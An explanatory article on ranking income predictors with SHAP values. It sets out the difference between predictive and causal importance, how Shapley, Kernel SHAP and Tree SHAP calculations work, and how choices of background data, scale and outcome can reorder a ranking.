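# Using SHAP values to rank predictors of income: what the rankings can and cannot tell policymakers

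## What a ranking of income predictors is asked to do

A ranking of income predictors lists personal characteristics, such as schooling, occupation and hours of work, by how much each contributes to a model's estimates of what people earn. To make one, researchers fit a machine-learning model to survey data and divide each estimate among the characteristics, often using SHAP values, a method based on game theory. *A Deep Dive into the Factors Influencing Financial Success* (Zhou and Ramezani, 2024) did this with a US survey of people born in the early 1980s. The top three predictors were highest degree, occupation and sex, in that order. Zhou and Ramezani called degree, occupation and yearly working hours "actionable" for people who want to earn more, and also offered their findings to policymakers.

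### The model behind the list

A predictor is any variable the model uses to estimate income, such as years of schooling, industry or age. Machine-learning papers call it a feature. The model is a rule that estimates a person's income, or income band, from their predictors. The analyst fits this rule to data on people whose incomes the survey records.

Many of these rankings, including Zhou and Ramezani's, come from tree ensembles. A single decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions (more than twelve years of schooling? more than 35 hours a week?) and gives everyone in the same group the same estimate, such as the group's average income. One tree is crude, and small changes in the data can reshape it, so an ensemble combines many. Random forests average trees grown separately on random parts of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting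 errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can tell how much schooling matters to the result by looking at several hundred trees, so analysts use SHAP.

A flexible model can fit the quirks of the people in its data so closely that it predicts their incomes very well but other people's badly. Before ranking predictors, analysts therefore set some people aside, fit the model to the rest, and measure its accuracy on those they set aside. If the model does little better on them than giving everyone the average income, the order of its predictors is of little use.

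### Three questions under one word

Readers of a ranking of income predictors usually want to know which factor is most "important". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that the word covers several kinds of relevance, which they distinguish by asking what it would mean for a variable not to matter at all. Applied to income, their definitions correspond to three questions that different people ask about the same ranking.

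| Question | Who asks it | A predictor counts for nothing when |
|---|---|---|
| What does this fitted model rely on? | An auditor checking a model already in use | changing it, with the other predictors fixed, never changes the model's estimate |
| Which information in the data predicts income? | An agency looking for people in need | it adds nothing about income to what the other predictors already contain |
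| What would raise incomes if somebody changed it? | A ministry choosing programmes | setting it to another value would leave incomes as they are |

The auditor wants to understand one particular model, including its flaws. If a lender's income model relies on a chance pattern in the data, the auditor needs to find that out. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that turns down a loan, where the applicant wants to know what in the bank's own model counted against the application. Similarly, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses SHAP values to check whether a model that predicts income from US census survey data treats groups equally.

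The agency wants to know which facts about a household carry information about its income, and a different model that fits equally well would serve it equally well. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) makes the same distinction, between engineers who want to check their own model and scientists who use a model only as a tool for learning about the world. These two aims can lead to different answers about the same variable. Chen and colleagues fitted a model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. To an auditor, body mass index has no role in that model. But it is correlated with waist size and so carries information about who dies, and one version of SHAP gave it credit even though the model never used it.

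A variable can predict an outcome well and still be useless to a ministry that wants to change that outcome. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from cancer care. The protein D-dimer helps doctors predict which patients will develop dangerous blood clots, but it does not cause the clots, because it appears in the blood only after clotting has begun. Owning an expensive watch might similarly predict income in a survey, but giving people watches would not raise their earnings.

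Published work often treats a variable's importance to a model as its importance in the real world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims of a type found in applied papers, such as "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon", and points out that no standard method of dividing a prediction among features supports them without strong further assumptions about how the data arose. The problem also occurs outside income research. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025), which ranks predictors of Brazilian pupils' test results, proposes that officials could judge a national teacher-training programme by whether the SHAP importance of teacher-related variables rises. But a successful programme could easily lower it. If every teacher reached the same standard, the teacher variables would no longer differ between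 schools, a model could not use them to tell pupils apart, and their importance would fall towards zero.

Arnold and colleagues go further and advise against ranking a forecasting model's predictors in all but a few cases, because the size and even the sign of each contribution depend on which other variables the model includes. That seems too strict for the auditor, who is asking about this particular model and its variables, but about right for the ministry.

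### Correlation, cause and a small diagram

Two variables correlate when knowing one helps in guessing the other, whereas one causes the other when changing the first would change the second. Carnegie Mellon's statistics lecture notes *Explaining, and Explaining Away, Inequality* (2022) illustrate the difference with drug companies, whose sales staff visit doctors. Doctors who get more visits prescribe more of the company's drugs, but the staff may be visiting the doctors who prescribe heavily anyway. In notation, $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of prescriptions among doctors who happened to get $x$ visits, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the distribution if the company set the number of visits to $x$.

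Data alone seldom settle which of the two a pattern reflects, so researchers write their assumptions down as a diagram. An arrow stands for a direct effect of one variable on another, and a missing arrow is a claim too: that there is no such effect. For income, a small diagram is enough to define the terms:

- family background → education
- education → occupation
- family background, education and occupation → income

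Research on social mobility uses a related model, a triangle of social origin, education and destination. According to the Oxford working paper *Education and Social Mobility*, scholars generally agree that origin is linked to destination not only through education, which is why the diagram has an arrow directly from family background to income. The diagram is a simplification that omits sex and hours of work. Someone who thinks parents also find jobs for their children would add an arrow from background to occupation.

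Family background is a confounder because it affects both education and income, which links the two even where education has no effect. Well-off parents pay for more schooling and also pass on money and contacts, so graduates would out-earn other people to some extent even if a degree did nothing. The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* illustrates this with simulated data for 10,000 people, in which college has a true effect of 2 on earnings and family income affects both. Comparing earnings by college alone gives 2.76, an overstatement of 38 percent. Adjusting for family income gives 1.995. This adjustment is enough because family income accounts for every non-causal link between college and earnings in the simulation, which researchers can't assume of real survey data.

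Occupation is a mediator, a variable through which a cause works, because education raises income partly by helping people get better-paid jobs. The total effect of education is the change in income from changing education and letting everything it influences, including occupation, respond. The direct effect is the change in income from changing education while holding occupation fixed.

Whether a ranking uses direct or total effects can change its order. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* (Green and Popham, 2019) used a survey of 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland to relate poor health to low education, manual occupation and low income. It assumed that education affects occupation and that both affect income. For each factor it reported an odds ratio, which is the odds of poor health in the disadvantaged group divided by the odds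 in everyone else. With all three variables in one model, as in a typical ranking, occupation came first (1.99), income second (1.68) and education last (1.44). But under the paper's assumptions, the figure for education in that model is only its direct effect, because the model holds occupation and income fixed, while the figure for income is a total effect. When total effects are compared for all three, education moves to first (2.43), followed by occupation (2.33) and income (1.68). The margins of error are wide and overlap, so these figures don't show which factor matters most for health in Scotland, but they do show that a single model can mix estimates of different kinds of causal effect.

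Which effect an institution should look at depends partly on what it controls. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the example of a hospital that wants to check that it pays men and women fairly. The hospital could reasonably compare people in the same occupation working the same hours, since it decides what it pays surgeons and has much less say in who becomes one. An education ministry has some say in who becomes a surgeon, so for the ministry the same comparison would hide much of the problem.

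The total effect also does not always split into a part that belongs to education and a part that belongs to occupation. Suppose graduates in professional jobs earn $50,000, everyone else earns $30,000, and a degree reliably leads to a professional job. The total effect of the degree is $20,000. But a degree without the professional job adds nothing to income, and neither does the job without the degree, so the direct and indirect effects add up to zero. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) shows that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is taking the degree away from a professional who keeps the job, which lowers their income by $20,000, so the total effect is 0 − (−$20,000) = $20,000. Any method that assigns some of the $20,000 to education and the rest to occupation is following a convention.

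### When a good forecast is enough

Prediction is still useful to governments. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that economists had neglected a class of decisions that require a forecast but no knowledge of causes. They compare someone in a drought deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first person needs to know whether the dance causes rain, while the second only needs to know how likely rain is.

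In their notation a policymaker chooses an action $X_0$ to get the best payoff $\pi$, which also depends on an outcome $Y$:

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0, Y)}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the value of the action given the outcome, and calculating it requires a prediction of $Y$. The last factor, $\partial Y / \partial X_0$, is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so the last factor is zero. The first term is zero for a rain dance, which has no value apart from any rain it brings.

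Their example is hip and knee replacement, which benefits only patients who live long enough to recover and enjoy it. Using insurance records for 98,090 older Americans who had the operation, they trained a model with 3,305 predictors on 65,395 patients to predict death in the following year, and tested it on the remaining 32,695. In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to lower-risk patients who also qualified would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived. This exercise did not require knowing why patients died or which predictor ranked first.

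Choosing whom to offer a cash benefit requires predicting how poor each household is, because a payment does more good the poorer the household. In many poorer countries the state has no reliable record of what households earn, so officials use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from things an interviewer can observe or ask about. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) lists housing quality, education and assets as typical inputs, and notes that more flexible machine-learning methods often improve the targeting only modestly. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that fifty or more low- and middle-income countries use such tests. If a tin roof predicts poverty, it belongs in the formula, whether or not a better roof would raise anyone's earnings. A ranking of predictors plays only a small part in this. It may help an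 agency shorten its questionnaire, but the agency needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by dropping each question.

Even here, a forecast of need may not be enough. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the poorest households also gained the most from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. It concluded that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. How much a household gains from a transfer is a causal effect, so an agency that cares about gains as well as need also has a causal question to answer.

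A model that forecasts an outcome well can mislead people who use it to decide how to change that outcome. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the documentation of the SHAP software, simulates a company whose customers are more likely to renew a subscription the more bugs they report, because heavy users both encounter more bugs and value the product more. The finance department can use that pattern to forecast revenue, but a team trying to keep customers would be wrong to conclude that adding bugs would increase renewals.

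A ministry choosing whether to fund more university places or a wage subsidy is in the position of that second team. Almost all the benefit of university places has to come through a change in graduates' incomes, so the ministry needs to know the total effect of a place on the people who would take it up. A list with "highest degree" at the top does not give that number, which might be much smaller than the gap between graduates and everyone else, as in the simulation where a true effect of 2 appeared as 2.76. The ministry also cannot hand out degrees. It can only pay for things like places, grants or teachers, each of which changes education for some people and not for others. Sex, third in Zhou and Ramezani's list, is the clearest case, because no programme would change it, though an equal pay law might change how much it matters to earnings.

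## Calculating SHAP values and turning them into a ranking

SHAP divides each person's prediction among the predictors. The analyst then averages the size of each predictor's contributions over many people and ranks the predictors by that average. The rule for dividing a prediction comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 published a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

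### Shapley's formula

Take a group $N$ of $n$ players. A value function $v$ gives the amount $v(S)$ that any subset $S$ of the group, known as a coalition, could earn by itself. Player $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the amount player $i$ adds by joining the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average increase in the total when $i$ arrives, taken over every order in which the players could arrive one at a time.

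*Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), a talk for US insurance regulators, works through the calculation for three people in a kayak. Alone, Alice covers 5 km in an hour, Bob 4 and Carol 6. Alice and Bob together cover 7, Alice and Carol 8, Bob and Carol 7, and all three 9. They could join the kayak in six orders. Alice adds 5 km in the two where she comes first, 3 km when she follows only Bob, 2 km when she follows only Carol, and 2 km in the two where she comes last. Her average is 3⅙ km. Bob's is 2⅙ and Carol's 3⅔, and the three averages add up to the 9 km they cover together.

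Shapley's rule is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the group plays two games, a player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in each.

These properties take the value function as given. In the kayak example, you can find the value of each crew by sending it out and measuring the distance. You can't run an income model on only some of its predictors in the same way, because it needs all of them to make a prediction.

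### From players to predictors

In machine learning, the players are one person's predictor values, and the amount to share is the model's prediction for that person minus its average prediction. Analysts have to decide what the model predicts when only some of the values are known. One early method trained a separate model on every subset of predictors, which for twelve predictors means 4,096 models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a single model and filled in the missing values from other people in the data. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, describes their sampling procedure. Each round picks another person and an order of the predictors at random, then builds two composite people who differ only in the predictor of interest. The difference between the model's two predictions is one estimate of that predictor's contribution, and the average over many rounds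 is its estimated Shapley value.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the approach its present name and software. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per predictor, and that among methods of this form only the Shapley formula has three properties. The base value and the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing predictor gets zero, and a predictor's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the predictor contributes as much or more, whatever the other predictors are. They defined SHAP values by filling in unknown predictors from people who share the known ones, which is conditional SHAP. For the calculation, they usually assumed that predictors are independent, which gives marginal SHAP, the version in the example below.

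Let $E$ be a person's education and $O$ a score for how well paid their occupation is. Both are on a standardised scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A model predicts log income, the natural logarithm of income, measured from the average person's:

$$f = 0.1E + 0.3O$$

A rise of 0.1 in log income raises income by about 10.5 percent. Someone one standard deviation above average on both predictors has $E = O = 1$ and a predicted log income of 0.4, which puts their income about 49 percent above the average person's. With neither predictor known, the model's average prediction is 0. With only education known, marginal SHAP fills in occupation from the whole population, where its mean is 0, so the prediction is 0.1. With only occupation known, the prediction is 0.3.

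| Order of adding | Education adds | Occupation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Occupation first | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The order makes no difference here because the model adds its two terms. The correlation of 0.6 makes no difference either, since marginal SHAP does not use it.

The people whose values fill the gaps are the background data, and the SHAP values depend on which people the analyst chooses. Suppose the analyst compares the same person only with people who have $E = 1$. Education contributes nothing, because everyone in the comparison has the same amount. If the average occupation score rises linearly with education, these people average 0.6 on it, so occupation contributes 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12. Molnar's chapter has a similar example, with a model that predicts the sex of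 penguins. When one male was compared with penguins of all species, his bill length made the largest contribution, and it wrongly pushed the prediction towards female. When he was compared only with his own species, his body weight was the main reason for the low predicted probability of being female.

Some analysts use a single reference person instead of a sample. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, warn against an all-zeros reference in particular. In their example, a model of height, weight and sex adds 10 to the prediction for women. If the data code women as 1 and men as 0, a man's sex contributes 0 to his prediction. If the codes are reversed, it contributes −10, even though the model's predictions are the same.

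### Kernel SHAP

Calculating SHAP values exactly takes too long for most models, so the software estimates them. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model because it needs only the model's predictions. It turns Shapley's formula into a regression. The steps for one person and twelve predictors are as follows.

1. Draw a sample of coalitions. Each is a string of twelve ones and zeros, where a one means "keep this person's value" and a zero means "treat it as unknown".
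2. For each coalition, make one composite person from every member of the background data, with the known values from the person in question and the rest from the background member. Run the model on all the composites and average the results. That average is the coalition's value.
3. Give each coalition a weight. With $M$ predictors, a coalition that keeps $s$ of them gets $\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$.
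4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the coalition values from the ones and zeros. Fix the intercept at the average prediction and make the coefficients add up to the gap between that average and this person's prediction. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

The weight of each coalition in the regression depends on its size. With twelve predictors, a coalition of one gets a weight of 1/12 and a coalition of six gets 1/3024, about 250 times less. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions get the most weight because they show what a predictor does on its own and what it adds when almost everything else is known. In the running example, the regression uses only two coalitions, education alone and occupation alone. Each has weight ½, their values are 0.1 and 0.3, and the regression returns exactly those numbers.

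Explaining one person's income using all 4,096 coalitions of twelve predictors and 100 background people would take 409,600 predictions. Sampling reduces this number, but the SHAP values then vary a little from one run to the next.

Step 2 ignores any link between the predictors. If age is known and height isn't, the composites for a one-year-old include every height in the data, and Sheh's slides end with a warning about six-foot babies. In an income model, the same step can produce a surgeon who left school at fourteen. Nobody like that is in the training data, so the model's prediction is a guess, which is then averaged with the other predictions.

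### Tree SHAP and its two versions

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg et al., 2019) sets out a faster, exact calculation for tree ensembles. A tree has a limited number of end points, or leaves, so the algorithm can go through it once and track what proportion of all coalitions would end up at each leaf. It then adds up the results over the trees, which the additivity property allows.

The two versions of Tree SHAP differ in how they handle a split on a predictor whose value is treated as unknown. The path-dependent version follows both branches, weights each by the number of training people who went down it, and needs no background data. The interventional version follows the branch that matches a background person's value, then averages the results over all background people. Like Kernel SHAP, it gives marginal SHAP values.

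A small tree shows how far apart they can be. Of 100 people, 50 have a degree. Forty of those 50 have a professional job, as do 10 of the 50 without a degree. The model predicts an income of $30,000, plus $10,000 for a degree and $20,000 for a professional job. The average prediction is $45,000, so the SHAP values for a graduate in a professional job, whose predicted income is $60,000, must add up to $15,000. The tree can split on the degree first or the job first and make the same predictions.

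| Version | Degree | Professional job |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about degree first | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about job first | $3,500 | $11,500 |

In the second row, when the degree is known and the job isn't, the path-dependent version weights the job branches by their shares among graduates, 80 percent of whom are professionals. The degree therefore gets credit for the job that usually comes with it. When the job is known and the degree isn't, the tree's first question, about the degree, still splits everyone 50–50, although 80 percent of professionals have degrees. The calculation accounts for the correlation in only one direction, which depends on the order of the questions. Path-dependent values are therefore a rough mixture of marginal and conditional SHAP. The imbalance partly evens out over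 hundreds of trees with different first questions, but not reliably enough to settle the order of education and occupation when they are close together in a ranking.

If a paper reports only that it used "TreeSHAP", readers can't tell which row applies. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the software uses the interventional version by default whenever the analyst supplies a reference dataset, so an analyst can end up using that version without having decided to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, including the value function and the reference, arguing that the numbers have meaning only relative to these choices.

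The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Let $T$ be the number of trees, $L$ the most leaves on any tree, $D$ the greatest depth, $M$ the number of predictors and $R$ the number of background people. Working through every coalition takes on the order of $TLM2^M$ steps per person, the path-dependent version $TLD^2$, and the interventional version $TRL$. With 500 trees, 32 leaves and a depth of 5, the path-dependent version takes about 400,000 steps. The interventional version takes about 3.2 million with 200 background people, the number the Tree SHAP paper used. Neither figure depends on the number of predictors, but working through every coalition would take about 790 million steps with twelve predictors and about 500 trillion with thirty. Methods that work on any model are also slower than the two tree versions. On the paper's kidney-disease data, which has 333 predictors,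 they would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach stable values.

Tree SHAP also replaced an older way of ranking predictors in trees, usually called "gain", which credits each predictor with the improvement in fit at the splits that use it. Gain considers predictors in only one order, the order in which the tree splits on them. *Explainable AI for Trees* illustrates the problem with a tree that predicts a high value only if several conditions all hold. The conditions matter equally, but a related method that also uses a single order gives those near the top of the tree far less credit than those near the bottom. Shapley's averaging over all orders removes this difference in the interventional version of Tree SHAP. In the path-dependent version, the tree's layout still affects the credit, as the degree example shows.

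### From individual values to a ranking

The usual ranking takes the SHAP values $\phi_j^{(k)}$ of predictor $j$ for $m$ people, ignores their signs and averages them:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|\phi_j^{(k)}\right|$$

The ranking orders predictors by their mean absolute SHAP value. Without the absolute values, education's positive contributions for well-educated people would cancel its negative contributions for everyone else.

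Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent predictors, the SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, the coefficient times the person's value minus the average. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore the size of the coefficient times the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. If education and occupation in the running example follow a normal distribution, that deviation is about 0.8, and the ranking scores are 0.08 for education and 0.24 for occupation.

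The score therefore depends on both how strongly the model responds to a predictor and how much people differ on it. Suppose a model of log income has two independent yes-or-no predictors. Holding a medical licence, as 2 percent of people do, adds 1.0, and living in the capital region, as half of people do, adds 0.1. If a share $p$ of people have a "yes" on a predictor, its mean absolute deviation is $2p(1-p)$, so the licence scores 1.0 × 0.0392 = 0.039 and the region scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The region ranks higher although its coefficient is a tenth as large.

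Averaging absolute values is also only one way to summarise SHAP values. Shapley's properties apply to the division of a single prediction, so they do not determine how to combine thousands of divisions into one ranking. If the analyst instead took the square root of the mean squared SHAP value, large contributions would count for more, and the licence would rank higher, at 0.14 against 0.05. The Tree SHAP team met this problem in a model of mortality, where many medical tests mattered little on average but a great deal for a few patients. They recommend showing a plot with a dot for every person beside the usual bar chart. In a study of income, the dots would show a handful of licence holders far to the right of everyone else.

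### The same model on different scales

SHAP values have the same units as the model output they explain. A model of income may predict dollars or log income. A model of whether someone earns more than $50,000 may produce a probability $p$ or the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the scale on which gradient boosting usually adds up its trees. There is no simple way to convert SHAP values exactly from one of these scales to the other afterward, because the transformation is non-linear, as the Tree SHAP paper explains.

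The ranking can change with the scale. In the earlier example, if someone who has no licence and lives outside the region earns $30,000, the licence adds more than $50,000 for the few who have it, because it multiplies income by 2.7. The region adds only a few thousand dollars for most people who live there. For the second outcome, suppose that 20 percent of people work very short hours, which lowers the log-odds of earning over $50,000 by 4, and that half have a degree, which raises them by 1.5. Working very short hours and having a degree are independent, and a full-time worker without a degree has log-odds of −2, a probability of 12 percent.

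| Output explained | Ranks first | Ranks second |
|---|---|---|
| Log income | Capital region, 0.050 | Medical licence, 0.039 |
| Income in dollars | Medical licence, $2,127 | Capital region, $1,632 |
| Log-odds of earning over $50,000 | Short hours, 1.28 | Degree, 0.75 |
| Probability of earning over $50,000 | Degree, 10.4 points | Short hours, 7.7 points |

Log-odds keep falling long after a probability is close to zero. Working short hours instead of full time lowers a non-graduate's chance of earning more than $50,000 from 12 percent to about 0.2 percent, while a degree raises a full-time worker's chance from 12 to 38 percent. Short hours therefore have the larger effect in log-odds but the smaller one in probability, and either order is valid. An agency that wants to know how many people each predictor moves across the $50,000 line needs the probability scale, and an economist comparing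 percentage differences in pay needs log income, so anyone publishing a ranking has to state which scale they used.

With some models, a predictor's scale can also affect its ranking. *Census income classification with scikit-learn*, an example in SHAP's documentation, uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict from US census data whether people earn over $50,000. The classifier bases each prediction on what the most similar people in the data earn, and it measures similarity by distance on the predictors' numerical scales. The example deliberately multiplies the occupation codes by 1,000. This puts people in different jobs far apart whatever else they have in common, so occupation dominates the 1,000 predictions the example explains. After the analyst standardises every predictor and retrains the model, marital status leads on average, while other predictors, such as capital gains, matter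 more for certain individuals.

SHAP described both models accurately. The first model did rely on occupation, though for a reason that has nothing to do with incomes. Sheh makes the general point that an explanation that looks absurd may be a good explanation of a bad model. Tree ensembles wouldn't have had this fault, because a tree only compares values with thresholds, and multiplying every value by 1,000 multiplies the thresholds too.

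### What one SHAP value says about the model

A marginal SHAP value measures how much a person's value of a predictor, compared with an average value, contributes to the model's prediction, given the background data. Readers often mistake it for a slope, which is how much the prediction would rise if the predictor rose a little. In the running example, the slope for education is 0.10 for everyone, but the SHAP value is 0 for someone with average education and −0.10 for someone one standard deviation below average.

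When the relationship between a predictor and income is curved, even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead. Suppose a model uses only weekly hours and predicts $50,000 at 50 hours, $46,000 at 60 hours and $40,000 on average. Someone who works 60 hours gets a SHAP value of +$6,000 for hours, yet the model would predict $4,000 more if they worked 50. Molnar's chapter also describes the mistake of reading a SHAP value as the amount the prediction would lose if the analyst retrained the model without that predictor. It recommends showing SHAP values alongside plots of how one person's prediction changes as a single predictor changes.

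*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a SHAP value may reveal little about how a model's prediction changes with a predictor. In the paper's setup, a user sees a predictor's SHAP value for one person and wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near that person, for example that the prediction rises with the predictor or that it falls. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose contributions add up to the prediction's distance from the average and which, for a model that is a plain sum of separate terms, credits each predictor with its own term. For any rule the user might follow, the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first description holds and the guaranteed rate when the second holds add up to at most one, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

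In the hours model, which has only one predictor, a person's SHAP value is their prediction minus the average prediction. If we change the model only for people who work 20 hours, so that the average prediction rises from $40,000 to $50,000, the SHAP value for the 60-hour worker goes from +$6,000 to −$4,000, even though the predictions near 60 hours are the same as before. The proof uses the same idea to show that, for any behaviour of a model near a person and any SHAP value for that person, some model has both.

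The theorem applies only if the model family is flexible enough to curve one way near the person and another way farther away, and if the background people are some distance from the person. Neural networks meet the first condition, but linear models don't, and for them the SHAP value is exactly the slope times the person's distance from the average. But even for simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the sign of the SHAP value differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

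They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, five of them ordinary tables such as credit applications. For twenty examples from each dataset, they moved one predictor at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP values were close to useless for telling whether raising or lowering the predictor would increase the output, or whether the model was sensitive to it at all. Simpler methods that look only at the model's slope near the example sometimes did much better on the tables. They recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and looking at the output. In one calculation, about 20,000 predictions were enough to detect over 90 percent of cases where a model responds to any of ten inputs, without false alarms.

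Tree ensembles predict in steps, so they don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and the experiments didn't include any. The weakness still applies to them, because the average in a tree model also depends on predictions for people very unlike the person being explained. The criticism doesn't apply to a ranking of income predictors if readers treat it as a list of what separates people's predictions from the average prediction, but it does if someone reads "hours worked: +$6,000" as advice to work longer.

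Later papers mostly accept the result but disagree about the remedy. *VARSHAP* (2025) agrees that SHAP depends too much on the model's behaviour far from the person whose prediction is being explained, and proposes a variance-based variant that focuses on behaviour near that person. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complicated functions and offer only negative results. It proves that crediting predictors one by one fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated predictors, and suggests crediting groups instead.

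Researchers who explain models with formal logic have criticised SHAP more harshly. *Explainability is Not a Game*, by Marques-Silva and Huang in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. For honours students the answer is always 1. For others it is 0, except for arts students, where it is 4 for those from rural homes and 7 for those from urban ones. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, honours status alone fixes the prediction at 1. Yet if all combinations of honours status, subject and home are equally common, her SHAP values are 0 for honours status, about +0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for science.

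Honours status gets a SHAP value of zero for this student because the amounts by which it raises and lowers the prediction cancel exactly over all orders. If nothing else is known, learning that she is an honours student lowers the prediction from the average of 1.42 to 1. If her subject is already known, it raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1. Under Shapley's dummy property, a predictor that never changes the prediction gets a value of zero, but a predictor with a value of zero can still change the prediction. When Marques-Silva and Huang changed the two arts figures to 2 and 3, honours status rose to first place for the same student, even though those figures don't affect the prediction for any honours student.

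They then checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs. One of the faults on their list appeared in more than 99 percent of the functions, but none had the complete reversal seen in the student example, where the only relevant input gets a value of zero and all the irrelevant ones get nonzero values.

The example is a problem for anyone who has to explain to this student why the model predicted 1. It matters less for a ranking, which averages over everybody, because contributions that cancel exactly for one kind of person seldom cancel for all the others. Over all twelve kinds of student in the first tree, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.22 for subject, 0.47 for honours status and 0.25 for home. These values fairly describe a model whose predictions vary mostly because of arts students.

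Critics of this work replied that logical relevance and SHAP values may measure different things. The logic-based method asks which facts guarantee the prediction, while SHAP divides up the prediction's distance from the average. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the same two researchers answer that they can't see what the scores could mean in such cases without misleading the people who rely on them. NeurIPS turned down a related paper of theirs, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which now carries a note recommending that readers see the public reviews. Their position has since developed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function to avoid the faults, while Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still cite the ordinary use of Shapley values as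 a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

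## Choosing the outcome, the people and the variables

Before fitting the model that SHAP will explain, the analyst must decide which income figure to predict, whom to include, which variables to use, how to code them and how to test the result. Any of these decisions can reorder the ranking without any change in the labour market.

### The outcome

A single survey may offer several outcomes to predict: earnings over the year, pay per hour, the logarithm of either, or whether someone earns more than a certain amount. Annual earnings and hourly wages are linked by an identity:

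$$\log(\text{annual earnings}) = \log(\text{hourly wage}) + \log(\text{hours worked in the year})$$

Even if hours have no effect on the hourly wage, a model of log annual earnings gives log hours a coefficient of 1. Suppose the running example's formula, $0.1E + 0.3O$, predicts the log hourly wage, and a quarter of workers put in 1,000 hours a year while the rest put in 2,000, regardless of education or occupation. Doubling hours adds 0.69 to log earnings, so the mean absolute SHAP value of hours is 0.69 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.26.

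| Predictor | Score when predicting log hourly wage | Score when predicting log annual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Education | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hours | 0 | 0.26 |

Hours worked move from last place to first because people who work twice as long at the same hourly rate earn twice as much, which follows from arithmetic and doesn't require survey data.

Switching to hourly wages doesn't always solve the problem, because many surveys don't ask salaried workers for an hourly rate. *Reading Week Homework*, a worked exercise from the London School of Economics, uses the 2019 US Current Population Survey. It takes the hourly rate for people paid by the hour and divides weekly earnings by weekly hours for everyone else. A salaried worker who works 40 hours but reports 50 therefore gets an hourly wage that is 20 percent too low. Many such errors create a link between long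 hours and low wages in the data, and a model that has hours among its predictors will use it.

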